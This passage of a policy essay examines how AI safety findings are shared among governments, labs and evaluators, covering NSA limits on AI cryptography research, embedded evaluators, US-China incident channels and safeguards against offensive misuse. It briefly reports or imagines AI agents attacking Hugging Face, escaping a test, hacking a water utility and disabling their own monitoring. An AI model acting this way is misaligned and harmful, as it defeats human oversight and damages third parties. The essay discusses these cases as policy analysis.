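But the NSA was also pressuring them. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused such research at the agency's request, according to two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, according to one of them, and Google's work came to a near standstill in November. VandeHei is less certain that every company complied. The joint statement does not mention a pause, but it includes what reads like a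 polite objection, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

The NSA was also considering permanent restrictions. These would require people in the AI industry to hold a government security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography, and would let the agency see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

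The NSA warned the public on 2 December, but if it had a standing right to see such findings first, it could choose between warning the public and spying each time a company discovered how to weaken a code. The company might never learn which it chose.

Not all developers resisted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said that the government was right to decide who sees what and when. The security expert Christopher Soghoian thought the effort would fail because foreign companies would continue the research. One of Reuters' sources complained that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months when Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones.

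The restrictions could be especially hard on foreign staff. A Dutch cryptographer at an American company might make a discovery and then lose the right to read it. Allied governments have a similar problem. Their banks and ministries use the same encryption, but in their statement the companies describe reporting the weaknesses only to the United States. The US government may have told its allies privately.

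This episode also suggests that safety findings can be lost even if no one uses them offensively. If a discovery halts research and leads to a demand for clearances, a company may decide not to look very hard for the next one. The joint statement defends the companies' tests on the ground that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

### Why public refusals may be missing

Thurnherr argues that companies might withhold information from an institute that handles it badly, especially if the institute has no power to demand it or doesn't know what to ask for. The prediction is sensible, but Thurnherr gives no example. In the best-known recent case of withheld access, which followed a request from the White House, UK AISI did not receive new American models.

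The lack of public refusals is weaker evidence of trust than it seems. A developer can send CAISI a model but withhold a report on a recent break-in without CAISI knowing the report exists. Confidential agreements may also hide disagreements over terms. On the other hand, the companies told the NSA about discoveries that would be extremely useful for breaking codes. They must either have trusted the agency to use the discoveries responsibly or have thought that withholding them would be worse.

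### Private evaluators

Some developers are also giving access to private testers. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access similar to that of its own staff, including company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

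Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. But it can require cuts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Two reviews that METR published on 5 November show how much these cuts matter. In one of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing.

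For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of its August risk report and a good deal of other unpublished data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The arrangement allowed METR to disagree in public, but readers can't check most of the evidence behind the disagreement.

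In November, OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on secure workspaces, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo also obtained the right to explain publicly the limits OpenAI placed on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

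Altman had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise.

These evaluators can examine things an institute misses if it sees only a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model may do serious damage inside the company long before its release, and that much depends on how well the company monitors it. Apollo's example is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test.

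However, private evaluators and government testers don't replace each other, and a company can use both. The private evaluators' projects at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly concern how models behave and how fast AI research is moving. A nonprofit can't readily use classified knowledge of nuclear weapons to judge a model's answers, and it has no authority to organise a national response to a dangerous flaw.

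A private evaluator has an advantage for a developer worried about diversion, because it isn't part of a government that has intelligence agencies. It also publishes its conclusions, so a foreign institute can read them as soon as the NSA can. But it learns a lot about how the developer works, which makes it an attractive target. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, and it doesn't identify them. It considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

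An American nonprofit such as METR must also obey American law, and its staff may later work for the government. A French or Chinese company might therefore see little difference between letting METR into its offices and letting CAISI in. It could choose an evaluator from its own country, but American customers might then have the same doubts about that evaluator's ties to the French or Chinese state.

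## Safety talks between the United States and China

China doesn't take part in the Network's joint tests, so its contact with the United States over AI safety consists mostly of talks. Scholars from the two countries have met regularly since 2019. Their governments held a formal meeting on AI in 2024, let the contact lapse, and agreed in 2026 to start again. In September 2026 they also agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Seventeen days earlier, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Accusations like these evidently don't end the talks, but they may affect how much either side reveals.

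### China's counterpart body

The China AI Safety and Development Association began in February 2025 with an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. Its representatives present it as China's version of an AI safety institute, but it works very differently. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing organisations that represents China in international discussions and advises the government. In its Chinese name, it is a "research network" rather than an association, and "development" comes before "safety".

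Tsinghua University in Beijing is its central member and provides its address and telephone number. Other members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research organisations under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its best-known figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

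A coalition can still work with foreign institutes. Canada and France also built their institutes out of existing bodies, and both belong to the Network. But the Chinese association doesn't appear to test models itself. Some of its members do, checking for example whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals or produce text that harms China's national image. Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work hard to judge. To compare results on a Chinese model, CAISI would first have to find out which member had tested the model and whether that member was free to share anything. The association could arrange a meeting but probably couldn't promise any findings.

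The association's exact relationship to the state is also unclear, though its leaders credibly claim to have the government's support. An American official who gave the association details of a safeguard weakness would therefore not know which parts of the Chinese government would see them. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, also works for the military industry. It belongs to the ministry that collects companies' reports of software flaws, some of which can reach Chinese intelligence. There is no evidence that the association has passed on anything in this way, and Chinese officials could raise a similar worry about CAISI and the NSA.

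### Unofficial dialogues

Scholars can discuss subjects that officials avoid, because scholars don't speak for their governments. Since October 2019, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the results as project reports by each side and three reports on terminology. Agreeing on terms matters because a warning about an AI "incident" is of little use if the two governments mean different things by the word.

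The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Western and Chinese scientists. At their meeting in Venice, the scientists identified research on verification as a possible subject for cooperation. In October 2025, participants in an unofficial dialogue on the digital economy agreed that AI poses systemic risks that no country can manage alone, according to the consensus text published by the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026). MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes a semi-official meeting in Beijing in August 2026, attended by Chinese government agencies and the Asia Society, an American organisation.

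None of these accounts mentions an exchange of findings about a particular model. Researchers do share much safety knowledge by writing papers together. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers and has stayed ahead since, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, even unofficially. Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, wants experts to be able to compare methods without worrying that taking part will harm their employers or make later travel harder, and suggests meeting online or in third countries. Changing the venue might help with visas, but it wouldn't protect Chinese engineers whose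 government thought they had said too much.

### The official record

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation and treated AI as a security problem, while China seemed to regard the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier talks on climate had done. That August the Chinese government expected a second round, according to its account of a meeting between the foreign policy chiefs Wang Yi and Jake Sullivan, which Geopolitechs translated in *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue on*. The second round did not take place.

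In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Accounts differ on whether they agreed to anything more. Bucknall and colleagues write that the leaders also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre who contributed to its 2026 report, describes only the principle of human control and thinks a complete ban on AI in such systems is unrealistic. A general who let AI sort radar warnings but made the final decision would comply with the agreement as Sun describes it, but would violate it as Bucknall and colleagues describe it.

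Trump and Xi revived the official dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that the two countries needed to work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance. Guo gave no agenda or date.

On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier for the economy, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. A Xinhua report in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the wider talks "candid, in-depth and constructive".

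On 25 and 26 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the governments announced an agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical, except that the White House calls the new forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls it the "AI Dialogue". In both, the governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another round of talks in November and a communication channel for incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that the two countries agreed to strengthen crisis communications between their militaries.

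In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the official talks have come to the work of AI safety institutes.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not gone into what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These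 reports do not describe a separate session of the new dialogue or any use of the incident channel.

### Chu's argument for talking

Some Americans defend the talks by arguing that they help the United States compete. Jeannette Chu was the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chu said at an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July 2026 that dialogue was "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that Chu then asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

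Chu may have meant trade restrictions rather than hacking, since a specialist in export controls might well see China's dependence on foreign chips as a vulnerability to exploit with a new restriction. Chu had also left the embassy long before and didn't speak for the administration. Chu was addressing an American audience and answering a common American objection, that the United States gives something away in talks with China and gets nothing back.

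Chinese officials can also read the claim by Chu, a former American diplomat, that meetings on model testing help Washington find weak points. The safest response for an official preparing for such a meeting is to send diplomats instead of engineers and to answer technical questions in general terms. An engineer who does attend also has more reason to be careful, because a colleague could later quote Chu to accuse the engineer of helping the Americans.

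This effect is probably small. Chinese officials surely already assumed that American diplomats report what they learn, since their own diplomats do the same. In the sharing model, Chu's remark raises a probability of misuse that was already high, so it would mainly affect items that China was close to withholding anyway.

Chinese scholars and former officials complain mostly about issues other than spying through safety talks. Xiao objects to sanctions, export controls and the habit of treating every Chinese advance as a threat. Shen Weizhong, a former foreign ministry official who now works for a Beijing think tank, said that "they won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once", meaning that China would wait to see what it got in return. Neither mentions spying, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't worry them, because someone who wants the talks to succeed would have little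 reason to bring it up.

Sun also uses the word "vulnerabilities", but in the opposite sense. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Sun as saying in September that an alert system "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust", and reports Sun's view that it requires only that they accept they have vulnerabilities in common. Either government could make that argument in public without giving the other a reason to say less.

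Chu's reasoning would be stronger if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on overseas access to these models. If American testers could no longer download them, the US government would depend more on its spies and on what Chinese officials chose to tell it.

### Accusations and agreement

The dialogue continued in September 2026 despite hostile measures. On 3 September Xiao advised both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. Five days later the NSA, CISA and the FBI published their advisory on distillation. China called the accusation "groundless", but its vice-premier still went to New York, and the two governments announced their agreement before the end of the month.

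In November, on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new American rule took effect that further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, according to the Reuters story *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (AsiaOne, 2026).

The simplest version of the claim is therefore wrong, at least for accusations and trade restrictions. But these events are a poor test of whether safety cooperation can survive such actions, because the leaders had many other reasons to meet. Both wanted to preserve a trade truce, and Trump wanted China to buy more American farm products. The Taiwanese political scientist Kuo Yu-jen argues that China's aim was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". If Kuo is right, China would have kept talking whatever it thought of American intentions on AI. Without the advisory, the two sides might also have agreed on something more detailed.

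The two-year gap after Geneva is just as hard to interpret. The United States restricted chip exports to China throughout this period, which may have made another round of talks less attractive. But Trump replaced Biden in January 2025 and then escalated a trade war, which would be enough to interrupt a new and fairly minor forum. Export restrictions did not prevent the Geneva meeting or the revival of the talks in 2026.

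None of these measures used a safety finding offensively. The advisory drew on evidence about how Chinese companies had used American services, and the chip rule needed no such evidence. China might react very differently if it discovered that the NSA had used something a Chinese scientist said in a safety meeting to break into DeepSeek. In 1999, accusations against the laboratories themselves helped end the Sino-American nuclear exchange.

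### What the incident channel could carry

Governments can keep attending talks while saying very little, so what each side discloses is a better measure of suspicion than whether it attends. The incident channel would test their willingness to disclose, because it depends on each government admitting that something has gone wrong. Neither has explained publicly which incidents count. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that they also haven't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

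An AI agent that a Chinese company is testing might escape and break into the computers of a water utility in Ohio. The Chinese government could say nothing. It could send a short alert stating that the agent is Chinese, that the break-in was an accident, and that the company has shut the agent down, along with the addresses to block. Or it could send a full report that also explained how the agent got past the company's monitoring.

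Sending the short alert would do China little harm. American investigators would probably find the intrusion anyway, and if they traced it to China, they might mistake it for an attack. An early warning could prevent retaliation. The full report would help American developers avoid the same mistake, but the NSA would also learn from it which of the Chinese company's defences had failed. China would have good reason to send the alert and withhold the report, and the United States would probably do the same if the agent were American.

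Each country has less reason to report an incident that the other can't see. If a model in an American laboratory disabled its own monitoring during a test, the staff stopped it in time, and nobody in China noticed, silence would bring no risk of retaliation. A report would reveal a weakness in the laboratory's controls and something about the model's capabilities. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, it might also give China a reason to sabotage the project. Theft is even harder to report. If someone stole an unreleased model from an American company, China would be an obvious suspect, and an alert could warn the thieves that the company had noticed.

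Either government might therefore report an accident that was already visible, but neither has an obvious reason to volunteer one that exposed a hidden weakness. Researchers could learn a lot from the hidden accidents, because they show how controls fail before anyone outside is hurt. But the channel could be worth having even if it only prevented one accident from being mistaken for an attack.

Even a short alert has to be believable, because a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. The recipient could check whether the intrusions stopped and whether the listed addresses matched its own records, but it would need to do so quickly. The two sides would also have to agree beforehand on what an alert should contain. Earlier lines of communication have not worked reliably. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts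 in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

They also quote Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, on doubts about whether the two countries would use the new system effectively. The arrangement so far does not include companies, although they would usually be the first to know about an incident. An American developer might hesitate to report an embarrassing failure to the US government if it expected the government to tell China.

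In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body modelled on the two countries' talks about safety at sea. It would agree on definitions, share routine information, set procedures for alerts and review incidents. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful from them. Definitions and procedures would be fairly easy to discuss even if the two sides distrusted each other, but reviews would be much harder because their purpose is to establish what a short alert leaves out.

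Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can test models, set thresholds and act on the results. The United States needs technical experts to judge an alert from China, but many of the government's best ones work for the NSA. The more capable these experts are, the more China may worry about what else they will do with the alert.

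Xiao would start with named contact points in the relevant agencies, and also wants the two countries to notify each other of weaknesses in AI systems. Recently, both countries have instead made such findings public. CAISI published weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, and China's National Vulnerability Database later publicly identified what it described as a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude. Alibaba then banned its employees from using Claude. Publishing a rival's flaw is politically tempting because it embarrasses the rival as well as warning its users.

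### Subjects with less risk

One example Bucknall and colleagues give of cooperation between rival countries is from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Sharing an AI safety technique could make sense for the same reasons if the technique made accidents less likely everywhere and revealed nothing about the model it came from.

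They favour research on verification because a verifier only checks a claim that someone has already made, such as that a developer trained a model on a particular set of data, whereas an evaluator tries to discover something new, such as what the training data was. If the method works as intended, the other side learns whether the claim is true and very little else. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, similarly limited the aircraft to certified sensors with an agreed resolution, so that observers could see what the treaty covered without seeing everything.

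Verification has risks of its own. Inspectors who count chips in a data centre may also notice how its owner protects it, and people who design checks for computer hardware may need to know a lot about it. A dishonest partner could hide a flaw in a jointly built tool and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws in them.

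Shared protocols mostly record common knowledge, and China and the West already have some they could compare. A research academy under China's industry ministry has published voluntary safety commitments that several leading Chinese developers signed, and many Western companies have their own safety frameworks. The main danger is political, because governments and companies often try to shape international standards to suit themselves. Bucknall and colleagues accept that this can reduce the quality of the work.

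Bucknall and colleagues are more cautious about evaluations, so they would begin with tests that reveal little about national security, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. One reason for their caution is that a good testing technique can also improve a model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products.

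That choice is safe technically but would be very difficult for these two countries. CAISI marked DeepSeek's models down for repeating Chinese Communist Party narratives, while Chinese testers look for statements that damage China's image. An answer that passes one country's test could easily fail the other's. Tests of whether an agent follows its user's instructions, or of how well a model works in different languages, would probably cause fewer arguments.

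The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described might or might not include sensitive information. Officials could explain how they choose a test's purpose and record its results without revealing much, and the Network has already published guidance on both. But if they also explained how they got a model to complete a difficult break-in, they would be sharing an elicitation method.

Bucknall and colleagues rank these subjects by risk but do not try to measure their benefits. Verification, for instance, is only useful once there is a specific claim to check, and Trump's "minimum guardrails" do not yet contain one. The agreement on military decisions is a little more specific, but an outsider would still struggle to check it, because an officer who studies a target for an hour and one who approves an AI system's choice in two seconds have both, in some sense, taken part in the decision.

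## Arrangements that could keep safety work separate from offence

Rivals can discuss harmless subjects with little risk, but allied institutes sometimes need to share dangerous findings, such as an unrepaired flaw. The institute sharing the finding will want some assurance about what the recipient does with it. Diverting a flaw to offensive use takes several steps: someone at the receiving institute learns of it, an offensive unit obtains it, and the unit uses it before the developer finds out. Other fields have found ways to interrupt each step, with mixed results.

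### Separating the institute from the spies

A government can keep offensive units away from an institute's tests and files by placing the units and the institute in different organisations, by making it illegal to share certain findings, or both.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, a spy agency, so it is not separate in this sense. A company that reports a software flaw to the centre is reporting it to part of that agency, however good the centre's intentions are. The centre's chief executive has the final say on whether Britain tells a company about a flaw or keeps it for intelligence work. SecurityWeek compares this to giving the FBI the key role in the United States, since the centre's main concern is harm at home. But Ciaran Martin, who ran the centre when Britain first published its rules in 2018, was also a director of GCHQ, and a committee report noted "unresolved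 tensions" over the centre's position.

Germany's equivalent, the BSI, belongs to the interior ministry, while the foreign intelligence service answers to the chancellor's office, so a report to the BSI doesn't go to a spy agency. But a separate office can still help when another part of the government asks. In 2015 the news site Netzpolitik published internal documents indicating that the BSI had helped the federal police develop software for monitoring suspects' computers, although the BSI had publicly distanced itself from such work.

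A law could make it a crime for an institute's staff to give unrepaired flaws to anyone with an offensive mission. American census staff already face up to five years in prison for revealing a person's answers. A foreign partner could read the statute, study the organisation chart and ask who attended a test, but it couldn't listen to conversations between former colleagues or stop a tester from taking a job at the agency the next year. The institute would also need enough experts of its own, as NIST's reviewers concluded after the encryption scandal. Otherwise, it would soon need the agency's help again.

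### Rules that bind the recipient

An institute that does share a finding can attach conditions to it. American intelligence agencies mark some documents "originator controlled", which means a recipient needs the originator's permission before passing them on. Intelligence services usually apply the same principle to secrets they receive from foreign partners. B's institute could mark a finding about a safeguard weakness for A's testers only, and A's institute would then need B's permission to show it to anyone else.

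The marking on a shared finding should cover its use as well as onward sharing. Cybersecurity teams around the world label reports with the Traffic Light Protocol, in which red means that only the named recipients may see the contents. The label doesn't restrict how those recipients use the contents, so an institute worried about offence would have to add a line such as "for defence only".

A Canadian case shows both the value and the weakness of such conditions. After the attacks of September 2001, Canada's federal police gave American agencies their files on an investigation that involved Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer born in Syria. The police attached no written conditions, against their own policy, and some of the information was wrong. In 2002 American officials detained Arar in New York and sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. A Canadian inquiry concluded in 2006 that the Americans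 had very likely relied on the police information. Written conditions would have required the Americans to ask Canada before using the information in this way, but Canada could not have forced them to comply.

Governments can also publish rules for deciding which flaws they disclose. GCHQ (2018) acknowledged that it does not disclose every flaw it finds, and described the Equities Process it uses to choose. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw first, followed by an equity board and an oversight committee. According to IPCO, the office that oversees British surveillance powers, the panel draws on GCHQ, the cyber security centre, the other intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. The board's chair usually comes from the cyber security centre, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, and the centre's chief executive chairs the committee.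 ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* adds that officials review every decision within twelve months.

GCHQ may keep a flaw secret only if there is a "clear and overriding" benefit to national security, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, Ian Levy, then technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre, said that the default was to disclose and that "we really do mean it". *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets a similar test, under which agencies disclose a flaw unless they have a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using it.

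In Britain, an official from outside GCHQ checks how the agency decides which flaws to disclose. GCHQ's director invited the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to oversee the process in 2018, and the commissioner's staff made two visits the following year. The commissioner's office, IPCO, says they recommended changes to how GCHQ makes the decisions. The oversight has had a legal basis since December 2022. The American government has instead told the public that it disclosed 39 flaws through its process in 2023, but not how many it kept, so outsiders cannot work out the proportion.

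Neither process would reassure country B very much. Both allow a government to keep a flaw in a foreign company's product secret if the advantage is large enough, which is what B fears. Both also make exceptions for flaws that arrive from partners. Under the American policy, an agreement with a foreign government may restrict disclosure, and the British process can skip flaws that a partner has already reviewed. So if B's institute marked a finding as originator controlled to protect it, the finding might escape the review that would otherwise favour telling the developer. B would do better to state in the marking itself that the developer has a right to know.

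Keeping a flaw secret also carries the risk that someone will steal the code that exploits it. The NSA exploited a weakness in Microsoft Windows for about five years and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen the agency's attack code. In May 2017 criminals used the code in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

These processes may not suit AI anyway. The governments wrote them for flaws in software, and it is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as one. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the American process must change because AI will soon find far more flaws than before. A committee that discusses each flaw for an hour can't keep up with thousands. The American government's answer is a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*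 (Geller, 2026) thought its promises were overblown but expected it to help organisations decide which flaws to repair first.

### Aviation's independent recipient

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain, but United had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so the FAA paid NASA, which has no power over them, to collect the reports.

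The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic describes what went wrong on a form and writes their name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts may call to ask questions. They then date-stamp the strip and return it, remove other identifying details, and add the report to a public database. If the danger is urgent, they alert the FAA or the manufacturer without naming the person.

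The FAA's rules forbid it to use these reports to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of an accidental violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Accidents and crimes are not protected, and NASA passes on reports of them with the names attached. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received about two million in all. NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity.

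An AI company could report a break-in to a similar body, which would remove the company's name and share the lesson with everyone else. An offensive unit that read the anonymised version would learn which defence had failed, but not at which company. Developers can already share information with private evaluators outside government, though these evaluators don't collect incidents from the whole industry.

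The aviation arrangement would transfer badly to AI, partly because its anonymity depends on thousands of pilots flying the same aircraft into the same airports. Only a handful of companies lead AI development, so a description of how an agent escaped its test environment would often identify the company. Frontier Security Institute's plan to remove companies' names has the same weakness.

Pilots could also see whether the FAA kept its promise, because the FAA sends a letter to any pilot it punishes. After a few years without such letters, they had good reason to trust the system. A company might never find out that its report had helped a spy agency, so even fifty years without evidence of misuse would give it much less reason for trust. A French developer also might not regard any American federal body as independent.

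### Agreed outputs and secure testing

Institutes can also leave the dangerous details out of what they share. CAISI might tell its partners that a model resisted seven in ten attacks of a certain type without describing the attacks that worked. The recipient would then have little to divert to offensive use. Thurnherr's tiers follow much the same logic. But withholding details doesn't stop the government whose institute ran the test from diverting the findings, and the partner has to take the result on trust.

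Joint testing in a secure facility would ease the second problem. Testers from both countries would work in the same guarded rooms, leave their phones outside, and take away only a form whose contents they had agreed on in advance. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a stricter method for nuclear inspections, using equipment that would measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show only a red or green light. It was difficult to satisfy both the container's owner, who wanted proof that the equipment recorded no secrets, and the inspectors, who wanted proof that nobody had rigged it.

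The Open Skies Treaty limited what observers could collect by letting the observed country inspect the aircraft before each flight or, as Bucknall and colleagues note, provide the aircraft itself. An AI developer could likewise provide the computers for a test, but the testers would then have to confirm that the machines were running the same model that customers would get. Testers could also still remember what they found, and a jailbreak may be short enough to memorise.

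The closest precedent is a centre that the Chinese company Huawei opened in Banbury, England, in 2010, where staff with British security clearances examined the source code of its telecoms equipment. Huawei paid for the centre, and the head of the National Cyber Security Centre later chaired the board that oversaw it. The board's annual reports severely criticised Huawei's engineering in general terms but gave no instructions an attacker could follow. They also said the defects did not appear to result from Chinese state interference.

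Huawei agreed to this because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain. It had no way to check whether GCHQ was using the centre's findings against Huawei's customers in other countries. Documents leaked by Snowden and published in 2014 gave it reason to worry, since they described the NSA breaking into Huawei's servers, partly to find ways into equipment the company had sold abroad. There is no public evidence that anyone misused the centre's findings. The case shows that a company from a rival state may accept such a risk if enough business depends on it. Alibaba would have a stronger incentive to do so than a developer with few foreign customers.

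### Telling the developer first

If an institute tells the developer as soon as it finds a flaw, an offensive unit can use the flaw only until the developer repairs it. If the repair takes nine days, the unit has at most nine days, compared with 99 if its agency can delay the warning by 90 days. Immediate disclosure is unusually robust because it doesn't require anyone to control what happens inside the government.

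The rule has to apply whatever the developer's nationality, because a government is most tempted to make an exception for a rival's model. Google followed a rule of this kind in 2021. MIT Technology Review reported that Google's security teams had found hackers using 11 unknown flaws in a counter-terrorism operation for a Western government. Google helped to close the flaws anyway. It could make that decision itself, but a government might order its institute to wait.

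Developers can check much of this. For a closed model on its own servers, a developer can look up when a tester's attack first worked and compare that date with the date of the warning. For a downloaded model, the institute could publish a digital fingerprint of each day's test log. After the repair, it would show the developer the log, and the developer could recompute the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered the log since. This would reveal later changes to the log, but not tests the institute never logged.

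For some findings, there is no suitable developer to notify. For example, no single company could repair the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026, and an elicitation technique isn't a fault.

If the institute warns a Chinese company about a flaw, China's rule on reporting flaws might oblige the company to pass the warning to its government. If American models share the flaw, the warning could help Chinese hackers attack them. The institute could reduce that risk by telling all the affected developers on the same day. But it would still be giving a possible adversary some help, which is probably the hardest part of the proposed rule for an American official to accept.

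### Neutral hosts and international bodies

An international body that belongs to no country that spies could receive the findings. Its staff could promise to take no instructions from governments, as most of UNMOVIC's inspectors did when it replaced UNSCOM. A neutral country could also host the work, but relying on neutrality alone would be risky. More than 100 governments bought encryption machines from Crypto AG, partly because the company was Swiss. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it and could read many of its customers' messages. Journalists did not reveal the full story until 2020.

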